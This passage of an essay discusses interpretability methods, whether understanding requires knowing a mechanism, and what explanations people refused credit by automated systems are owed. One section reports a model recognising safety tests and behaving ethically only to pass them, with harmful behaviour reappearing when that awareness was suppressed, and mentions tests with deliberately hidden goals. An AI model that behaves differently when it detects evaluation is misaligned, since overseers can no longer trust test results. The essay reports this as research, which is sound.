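- **Other amounts.** The researchers used the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. The swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount, although carrying has nothing to do with adding, say, 7.
- **Removal.** When they removed the two coordinates from the network, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%.
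- **Geometry.** The direction that separated the two kinds of sum was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine variable, the link between a subject's number and its verb, the two directions could be lined up.

The removal test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network can take over when one is removed, as the backup heads did in the task with Mary and John. Llama could also have a carry variable in a form that linear maps can't find. But the evidence that first seemed to reveal the variable is now weak, because the same method produces equally good evidence for nonsensical claims.

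### Allowing only simple maps

Researchers could respond by allowing only rotations, and the way scores change during training gives some support for this. As a Pythia model with 410 million weights learned the names task, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The most flexible map scored close to 100% from the start, before the model had learned anything. Geiger and colleagues add that later parts of a network can plausibly read information easily if it is in a linear form.

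Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information in a form those maps can separate, which may sometimes be false. Some small networks that learned to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a distance along that direction, and no linear map separates the two. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but a year later Sutter, Yao and colleagues wrote that evidence of more complex representations was growing. A search limited to linear maps can't test the assumption, because it would miss the exceptions.

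Sutter, Minder and colleagues noticed that even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves. They lean towards believing that the names task has a linear representation, but say they can't justify this formally. Restricting the maps rules out lookup tables, but it can hide variables the model actually uses and doesn't reliably stop the maps from learning the task themselves.

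### Testing explanations on new cases

Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave the definition permissive, so that a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map works, because the map at least shows how to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested situations.

One example is a child who succeeds at the task with two pairs when the pictures show shapes and faces. If the child has learned the three-step algorithm, they should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. Failure would show that the child had learned something narrower. Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Variables they found with linear maps have helped them predict how a model handles altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies in a certain range when the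 currency changes.

This standard handles the untrained language models well. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the alignment map on one set of names and tested it on another, even the flexible map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. The earlier perfect score on the untrained model had apparently depended on having seen the names before.

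Parasite features are harder to catch this way. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They found a map that made the topic, food or entertainment, control the answer. On nouns and adjectives not used in the search, swapping the topic raised the odds of the intended answer about 37-fold. The parasite was imperfect, since swaps between two sentences on the same topic also shifted the answer. But it generalised to new words because the activations for new food nouns still fall on the food side.

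Whether a test on new cases helps depends on which cases the researcher chooses. Ordinary behaviour is enough to refute the rule about gender and verbs, which wrongly predicts that the model will write "The woman next to the counter are". Ordinary behaviour can't refute the carry algorithm, which gives the right answer to every sum. The useful prediction for that algorithm was that removing the variable would damage addition, but removing it had little effect. The XOR network has only four possible combinations of inputs, so there are no new cases to try apart from small amounts of noise. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that for a single, fully specified behaviour, it is hard to see what more one could demand than a successful alignment.

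### Avoiding the search for a map

Researchers can also test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva create variants of each network by changing parts that seem irrelevant to the task. They then check whether one network's activations resemble those of the other network's variants as closely as those of its own. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the resemblance should be equally close.

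They tried this on 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between networks that sorted and 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted. On the names task, similarity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits. If a small model matches a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. But they still have to identify the irrelevant parts correctly, and the comparison again relies on linear maps.

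People who build their own networks can also choose the alignment in advance. The Stanford AI Lab describes interchange intervention training, in which a network learns to give the right answers after swaps as well as on ordinary inputs. For example, researchers would train the network that adds three numbers to output 14 when the first sum comes from the other run. Because they decide before training which activations will hold the sum, they don't run a search that could find a convenient map. This method doesn't help explain an existing model unless researchers can retrain it.

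### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that a network has more than one valid explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it helps people predict and control its behavior.

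This works for the XOR network. Two algorithms with different steps both had perfect scores. Each correctly predicts what happens when we swap the activations that its own map assigns to its variables, and their predictions don't conflict for any experiment. Someone who wants to control the network can use either.

An alignment search works much less well for the mortgage lender. In Tripathy and Buckmann's study, racially distinctive names changed Gemma's activations but not its decisions. The decisions flipped only when the researchers magnified the difference in activations. These are nearly the conditions for a parasite feature, because a linear map can detect a small difference and produce a large one. An alignment search might therefore find a "race variable" that controls approvals in a model whose decisions don't depend on the applicant's name.

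An auditor who relied on that variable could accuse the lender of discrimination that never happened. A lender who deleted it to make the model fairer might find that hardly any decisions changed, just as Llama kept adding correctly. The variable would still pass a test of control, since swapping it would turn refusals into approvals. But an explanation that offers only control isn't enough for the auditor, who needs to know whether race affected the decision when nobody was intervening on the model's activations.

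## Whether understanding requires the mechanism

In 1989 the social theorist Jon Elster argued that naming the cause of an event doesn't fully explain it: "the causal mechanism must also be provided, or at least suggested". The auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model used race is making the same demand. One argument for it has three premises:

1. Several mechanisms can produce the same effect.
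2. Those mechanisms lead to different results when conditions change or someone attempts a repair.
3. Understanding something includes being able to say what would happen in such cases.

If all three are true, someone who knows only that changing the postcode changes the decision doesn't yet understand the decision.

Suppose the lender tries to fix the refusal by leaving the postcode blank on every form. If the model refused the applicant because the postcode didn't match the employer's address, this removes the mismatch and the applicant may get the mortgage. If the model used the postcode to guess the applicant's race, it might make the same guess from the applicant's name and refuse again. Both mechanisms fit the result of the lender's original test, so the lender can't tell from that test whether the fix will work.

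McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that science normally faces many incompatible mechanisms that agree on the cases observed so far but diverge sharply when someone intervenes. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed disease on bad air could point to outbreaks near swamps and sewers, and cleaning up foul places often did improve people's health. Germ theory explained the same facts, but it also predicted that clear, odourless water from a contaminated well could make people ill, which the bad-air theory did not.

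### Feeling that one understands

The third premise defines understanding partly by what a person can do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people's own sense of how well they understand something is a poor substitute for testing what they can do. They asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and answered questions that depended on the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than they had at first.

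Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand how devices work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as film plots or how to bake cookies. They suggested it arises partly because people who can name a device's parts, or see them working, mistake this for knowing how the parts produce the result. An explanation such as "The model looks at house prices" could easily create the same illusion.

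The experiments also show that people manage well without knowing the mechanism. The students had presumably used zips and toilets for years, and would have needed to know how they worked only to repair them.

McCormick thinks large language models make it easier to believe that a question is settled. A model asked to explain some data may give one fluent account even though several incompatible mechanisms fit. McCormick calls this "narrative collapse" and notes that scientists do it too, though more slowly. How often models do it is still an open question.

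### Lemons and limes

Lemon juice worked against scurvy in the British navy before anyone knew that the disease comes from a lack of vitamin C. According to an older account quoted in *How the Cure for Scurvy was Lost* (2015), the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810, after the navy had begun giving its sailors the juice. This comparison is between different years rather than randomly chosen crews, but few other changes could explain such a large drop.

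Many people believed the acid in the juice cured scurvy. As BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* describes, the navy later replaced Sicilian lemons with West Indian limes, which people thought were more acidic and therefore better. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and contact with air or copper pipes destroyed some of that, so scurvy came back. The crew of the *Investigator*, which went to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed remarkably free of the disease for two years. The crews of the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, which sailed in 1875 with lime juice, suffered badly by the end of their first winter.

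Not knowing the mechanism also made the effect harder to recognise. James Lind, the naval surgeon who had tested citrus fruit on sailors in 1747, recommended concentrating the juice by heating it. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, so later observers were unknowingly testing a different treatment. As the James Lind Library notes, it is unsurprising that they found no benefit.

The case supports the argument, but the navy went wrong partly because it trusted a false mechanism. Vinegar and sulphuric acid had already failed to cure scurvy, which was good evidence against the acid theory. Sailors would have been safer if the navy had ignored all theories and kept using what had worked. But without a mechanism, it is hard to say what counts as the same treatment. The navy could have credited its success to citrus fruit, acid, fresh juice or Sicilian lemons, and each explanation would have allowed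 different substitutes.

### A plausible mechanism that cost lives

Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It first gave patients the drugs, which sufficiently reduced the extra beats in about three-quarters of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

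Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

In mediation analysis terms, the drugs changed the mediator as planned, but their total effect was harmful. Either the extra beats weren't what killed people, or the drugs did more harm by another route than good by this one. Doctors had confirmed one step of the mechanism in each patient, but they were wrong about the outcome, and only counting deaths could reveal the mistake.

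The trial's result was clear, but it included only people who had recently had a heart attack, so doctors were unsure how far the result applied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the warning to other heart conditions without direct evidence. To know which of those patients the drug endangers, doctors would need more trials or an account of how it kills.

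### Finding a cause and understanding it

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether scientists need mechanisms to establish causes. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. CAST is a good example of why evidence of a mechanism isn't enough alone. Evidence of a difference can also mislead when a confounder produces the difference, and a plausible mechanism makes that less likely.

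Alex Broadbent replied in 2011 that epidemiologists can and should infer causes without worrying about the mechanisms behind them. He considers it bad methodology to wait until someone has identified the mechanism. Researchers had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, long before they knew in detail how it does so. But Broadbent also accepts that a general causal claim implies that some mechanism exists. This brings his position closer to the one he was answering, because researchers can have evidence that a mechanism exists without being able to identify it.

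Broadbent's case is about how to discover causes, so it doesn't weaken the argument about understanding. His case is even stronger for software than for medicine, as the lender's two runs show.

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that such knowledge is worth much without a mechanism. Gelman (2025), in *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important*, recalls learning in 1985 that a randomised experiment can measure an effect without any account of the process. He now thinks that such an effect is "rarely useful", and gives four reasons:

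- Most effects are small, so data alone rarely measure them precisely.
- Researchers almost always want to apply the result to people outside the study.
- They want to know how the effect varies from person to person.
- Even when an experiment does find a clear effect, they will want to know the mechanism for later work.

He makes some allowance for screening, in which researchers test many drugs or genes for clear effects and then study the promising ones in detail.

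AI researchers have less trouble measuring small effects because they can rerun a model thousands of times. But the concerns about new cases and variation apply fully, since a lender tests its model on past applicants and uses it on future ones.

A doctor who commented on Gelman's post gave the example of drugs that lower cholesterol. The more these drugs lower cholesterol, the more heart attacks they prevent, so doctors adjust the dose until a patient's cholesterol reaches a target. If trials had recorded only deaths and heart attacks, doctors would know that the drugs work on average but not when to increase the dose. The doctors in CAST also relied on an intermediate measurement, but nobody had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives, whereas evidence links lower cholesterol to fewer heart attacks.

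### Testing instead of understanding

Someone who rejects the second premise might say that different mechanisms can give the same outputs in every case that matters. The program that flags incomplete files can receive only four kinds of file, so anyone who has tested all four can rely on it, whichever way its programmer wrote it. Repeating the tests after a repair will show whether it still works.

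Most AI systems accept too many inputs to test them all. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. Testers have to use a sample and assume that future cases will resemble it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, report the view that extensive testing partly removes the need to understand a system's inner workings. They object that it is unclear how to tell when the tests are numerous and varied enough. Networks can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and imperceptible changes to an image may completely change the output.

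Tests can also miss a problem that takes time to appear. Symptoms of scurvy may develop only after four to eight months on a poor diet, so a crew could complete a three-month voyage on useless lime juice and report that it worked.

AI models present a further difficulty because some can detect when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, reports that when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful or dishonest behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

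The DeepMind team warns that an intervention like this can have side effects, so researchers must check that the change in behaviour comes from the model's reduced awareness of the test. Still, the original tests couldn't show how the model would behave in ordinary use. The researchers needed to know something about what was happening inside the model, though what they knew was far from a full account of the mechanism.

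### Learning about the world from an opaque model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that when people try to learn about something with a model they don't understand, the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent.

The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, although no coin needed a majority of its own kind nearby. The mechanism is completely visible, but it explains segregation in real cities only if people there move for similar reasons. Researchers didn't test this until many years later.

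Nor does it matter whether someone runs Schelling's model with coins or on a computer. Sullivan makes the same point about a climate model that has to compute factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program keeps a running product. Another sets up the whole chain of multiplications before working any of them out. A climate scientist can ignore the difference because both give 5,040. (The difference can matter to an engineer, since the second program uses more memory and will fail sooner on very large numbers.)

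Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** One network identifies melanoma from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- **Future illness.** Deep Patient, which researchers trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 conditions. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions rather than disease.
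- **Sexual orientation.** A third network guesses from dating-site photographs whether people are gay or straight. Its developers suggested that it supported a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picked up grooming habits and conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Since the three examples are equally opaque but offer different amounts of understanding, Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain the difference. The comparison shows that evidence about the world matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because opacity could still limit understanding in all three.

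The comparison with factorials is also weak. A climate scientist knows what function the program computes and doesn't need to know how, but people usually don't have a short description of the function a neural network computes. They also have to know what evidence a network uses before they can find out whether that evidence is relevant to disease. For this, Sullivan relies on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer. But one study found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the trained network with random values, so those maps can't have shown much about what the network had learned.

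In a later paper, Sullivan says that what matters is the "higher-level abstract features" a model relies on and the outside evidence for them, rather than the inner details. This is sensible, but it requires some knowledge of the model's algorithm, which people lack when they ask whether a lender's model uses race. Sullivan also accepts that a complete black box, where people know only the inputs and outputs, gives very little understanding.

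Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle. In Jensen's view, a successful network is linked to the world because it has learned real patterns from data, but the causal mechanism that produces those patterns in the world remains unknown. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related complaint in April 2025: AI now predicts DNA and protein data much better, but its predictions often give biologists no insight.

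The lender's case differs from these because the refused applicant wants to understand the model's decision, not the housing market. Sullivan asks whether people can use a model to understand something else, and agrees that opacity can prevent them from understanding the model itself. The objection therefore doesn't apply here.

### A difference of degree

On Woodward's account, a mechanism consists of further effects, each connecting one part to the next. This conflicts with the argument's assumption that knowing an effect and knowing a mechanism are separate. A reader of Gelman's blog pointed out that Newton's law of gravity predicts the attraction between masses but doesn't explain how it occurs. Whether the law counts as a mechanism therefore depends on the question, since it helps explain the tides but not what gravity is.

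This objection seems right, and it changes the conclusion. A list of effects doesn't become an explanation at any particular point. Someone who knows that the postcode affects the decision understands the decision a little, and someone who also knows that the effect runs through an estimated house price understands it better.

What a person needs to know depends on the question. McCormick calls a question identified when every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. The lender's two runs identify whether this applicant would have got the mortgage with the other postcode. They don't identify whether leaving the postcode blank will end the refusals, because the mechanisms that remain possible imply different answers. To find out, the lender can look inside the model or try the change on many applications.

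Understanding requires enough of the mechanism to answer the questions that matter, which is sometimes none of it and hardly ever all of it. A person who knows only one effect usually can't tell in advance which questions will matter. For example, the navy knew that lemons prevented scurvy, but it didn't know that it would later want to replace them.

### How much of a network to explain

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have had a version of this argument since 2025, when several prominent people questioned whether the field should keep trying to explain whole networks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that it shouldn't. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and that AI models are complex systems too. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation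 that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. If it omitted rare cases, it would miss the ones where accidents tend to happen.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task, but the parts the team identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many units,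 which researchers can use to detect and change a model's behaviour without tracing every step.

The point about compression is convincing for a complete account of a large model, but less so for a single behaviour, since an explanation of one refusal doesn't have to cover everything else the model can do. Williams and colleagues also reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to start from the smallest parts. A pattern across thousands of units can be part of a mechanism, as a single unit can. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call a mechanism, but it remains open whether people can safely rely on such patterns without knowing how the model uses them.

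In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts is more optimistic than the critics. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. But nobody designed the organisation that emerges in training, so having built the network is less of an advantage than Potts suggests.

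Nanda, one of the field's founders, has become more doubtful. In September 2025, Wiblin introduced an interview with him by reporting that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Three months later, Nanda's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems and measuring its success at each. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on technical measures, such as how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, but had learned little about whether they were useful. Its main example of the new approach was Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, because a direction found from a single pair of contrasting prompts had been enough.

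The team doesn't reject understanding as a goal. In one test it recommends, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. This test comes close to the third premise because it measures understanding by the questions a person can answer.

Some readers thought the team had given up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and that researchers who must justify every project by its likely benefits will miss such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that judging interpretability tools by a chosen measure of success pushes understanding aside.

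Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software fixed by changing settings at random, where nobody can predict when it will break again. If researchers know why a method works, they are more likely to foresee which changes to future models will make it fail. The navy lacked this kind of knowledge when it replaced lemon juice with lime juice, which protected poorly against scurvy.

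The names-task circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao says his team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, and that a person can often understand the result in a day. However, the team did this by training new models with very few connections, so it hasn't yet shown that existing models can be explained as simply.

One reader replied that to answer even a single question about a model correctly, researchers must rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn the answer. Doing this perfectly would require knowing the whole model, which no person can. The same reader agreed that ambitious research is more likely to remain useful for very different future AI systems. Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, so researchers have to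 measure their progress with weaker ones. CAST is a warning about acting on explanations that have passed only weak tests, and for now anyone who uses such an explanation to make a model safer also has to check how the model behaves.

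## What a person subject to an automated decision should be told

Someone whose mortgage application has failed may want an explanation for several reasons. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result. Explanations can also be used for auditing, usually by a regulator or researcher who wants to know how the system treats everyone.

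### What each purpose requires

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel distinguishes three things that people can know about a computer system:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the system follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on one particular occasion, including the data and the hardware.

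Creel argues that people can know the algorithm, what the code does, or what happened on a particular run without knowing the other two. For example, cosmologists compared two standard software packages that were supposed to implement the same model and found unnoticed coding errors. They had known the algorithm but not what the code did. Even correct code can go wrong on a particular run, as when cosmic rays corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope.

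An applicant who wants to understand a refusal needs functional transparency, but only for cases like their own. Creel thinks LIME, which scores input features using a simple imitation of the model, can provide some of this, even though the model itself never uses the imitation's formula. A trace of every step would not help the applicant, though it might help the engineers who maintain the system.

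Contesting a decision often starts with run transparency. A lender may have used an old address or another person's debts, and the applicant can't find the mistake without seeing the data. If the data are correct, the applicant may still object to the rule the lender applied, but this requires functional transparency.

Auditors need functional transparency across all applicants and need to know where the data came from. Creel's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the scores will reflect that, and auditors won't be able to see this from the algorithm or the code.

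An applicant who wants a different result next time needs to know what would change the model's answer, and can learn this without being told how the model works.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter and colleagues imagine a lender that tells an applicant it refused them because their income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. They call this a counterfactual explanation. It states which values produced the decision and which other values, with everything else unchanged, would have produced a different one.

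A computer can search for such an explanation. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model and y′ the desired result. The computer looks for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part is large if the altered application misses the desired result, and the second is large if the altered application differs a lot from the real one. After each search, the computer increases λ, which increases the penalty for missing the desired result, and searches again until the result is close enough. This resembles training, except that the computer adjusts the application's data and keeps the model's weights fixed.

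Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical gap between people's values for feature k and the median. A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. This formula also tends to alter only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to four times the number of years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. Someone who earns £40,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 40 + 12 = 52. Either an income of £48,000 or five years in the job would have been enough.

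Which of these is "closest" depends on the distance formula. If the typical deviations are £10,000 and four years, the £8,000 change in income has a distance of 8/10 = 0.8 and the two-year change has a distance of 2/4 = 0.5, so the computer reports the years. If the typical deviation in years is two, that second distance rises to 1, and the computer reports the income instead. Both statements are true in either case, so a lender that gives only one is choosing which true statement the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues say that offering several will often be more informative.

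They tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they asked what changes to these inputs would have produced an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the answers were absurd. One student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, and race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, took values such as −0.3.

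The researchers then allowed only 0 or 1 for race and switched to the weighted distance. The nearest counterfactuals for both Black students now changed their race as well as their exam score. One student would have received an average prediction if they had been White and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28.

This is good evidence that the network's predictions for these students depended on race. But the explanations for the three White students didn't mention race, although the same network had produced their scores. Wachter and colleagues warn that a trait may be relevant even if a counterfactual leaves it out, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. They expect large statistical studies to be better at finding systematic bias. If the form has no field for race, explanations found by searching its fields can never mention race, even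 when the postcode is a proxy for it.

### Changing a form and changing a life

The applicant with a score of 52 might treat the counterfactual about income as advice and look for a job that pays £48,000. But starting a new job resets the number of years in the current job to zero.

| | Income (£ thousands) | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 40 | 3 | 52 | refused |
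| Only the income entry changed | 48 | 3 | 60 | approved |
| New job at £48,000 | 48 | 0 | 48 | refused |
| One more year in the old job, with a £4,000 rise | 44 | 4 | 60 | approved |

The new job lowers the score, while a pay rise half the size would be enough if the applicant stayed in the current job another year. The lender correctly described what the model would do with a different income and the same number of years in the job, but not what would happen if the applicant took steps to earn more.

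Researchers studying algorithmic recourse look for actions that would reverse a decision. To predict the result of an action, we need a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances as well as the lender's model. For example, if a loan applicant changes jobs, we replace the equation that determines the job in the causal model, recalculate the applicant's income and years in the job, and then use the lender's model to calculate the new score. If we change only the job field on the form, we skip this recalculation and may predict the wrong score.

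Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the variables as independent. They defend this partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. The second reason is a good one, because correcting an income that a clerk mistyped won't change the person's years in the job. A counterfactual that changes only income therefore gives the right answer. This makes such counterfactuals more reliable for contesting a decision than for planning how to get a better one. Wachter and colleagues also suggest combining changes, such as a new income with a new career, to describe more realistic possibilities.

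Some changes that would raise an applicant's score are impossible, such as becoming younger. Even a realistic plan can fail, because the lender may replace its model before the applicant reapplies. Other changes may raise the score without making the applicant more likely to repay, which is one reason companies give for keeping their algorithms secret.

### Which routes count as discrimination

Whether a refusal is unfair can depend on how a trait such as race influenced it. Suppose a lender's score is

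S = I − 3P − 2R,

where I is income in thousands of pounds, P is 1 for a certain postcode and R is 1 for a minority applicant. All the minority applicants live in that postcode and nobody else does. They earn £45,000 on average, and everyone else earns £50,000. Their average score is 45 − 3 − 2 = 40, compared with 50 for the others.

Race affects the score in this example along three routes. It costs minority applicants 2 points directly, 3 through the postcode and 5 through their lower income. Path-specific fairness is a standard that sorts such routes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and requires the unacceptable ones to have no effect. The calculation extends the method for separating direct and indirect effects. If income is the only acceptable route, we keep it at the value it would have for the other group, I(0), and let race change everything else:

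S(1, P(1), I(0)) − S(0, P(0), I(0)) = (50 − 3 − 2) − 50 = −5.

The size of the unfair effect depends on which routes we object to:

| Unacceptable routes | Unfair effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Race directly | −2 |
| Race directly, and through the postcode | −5 |
| All three | −10 |

The last row is close to a standard that Wachter and colleagues attribute to Kusner and colleagues, under which a decision is fair only if it would have been the same had the person been of a different race or sex.

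We cannot determine which row to use by measuring the lender's model. The lender may say that income is a legitimate factor because it affects whether people can repay. An applicant may reply that the income gap comes partly from discrimination by employers, and that the lender is passing that discrimination on. The routes can also overlap, such as when living in the district makes it harder to find well-paid work. Somebody then has to decide whether an effect that runs from race to address to income is acceptable.

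A more basic objection follows from Holland's view that race cannot be a cause. On that view, it is unclear what it means to talk about the income this applicant would have had as a member of another race. Anyone who agrees with him can still compare groups, but can't call the result an effect of race on the applicant.

The mechanism inside the model matters most for the route through the postcode. Many people would accept the 3 points if the model uses the postcode to estimate the value of the house, but hardly anyone would if it uses the postcode to infer the applicant's race. An auditor therefore can't classify the route without knowing how the model gets from the postcode to the score.

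Asking the public which factors are fair doesn't remove the need to explain a decision to the person it affects, because a feature that looks harmless can still carry the influence of race. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which algorithms became less accurate and slightly more racist when they mostly used features people believed to be fair.

Governments can also reclassify a route while the lender's model stays the same. In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race. Under the regulation's "effects test", a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it harmed one group disproportionately and the lender lacked a sufficient justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, published a rule in April 2026 that removes this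 test. The change takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm summary *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Four organisations have sued to challenge the rule (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

Under the new rule, using a neutral factor no longer violates the regulation just because its effect is disproportionate. Treating applicants worse because of their race is still illegal, so it matters more than before whether a factor is neutral or a disguised use of race.

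### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that CK's finances weren't good enough. CK asked how the agency had reached this result, and the dispute led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

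The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent CK a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's.

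The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The court held that this provision gives people a right to an explanation, so that they can express their views and challenge the decision. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such binding right.

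The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must understand how the company used that data, but the press release isn't binding.

Sending the person a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete printout of a neural network's arithmetic fails as an explanation for the same reason. The court adds that a company must explain its process even when it is complicated.

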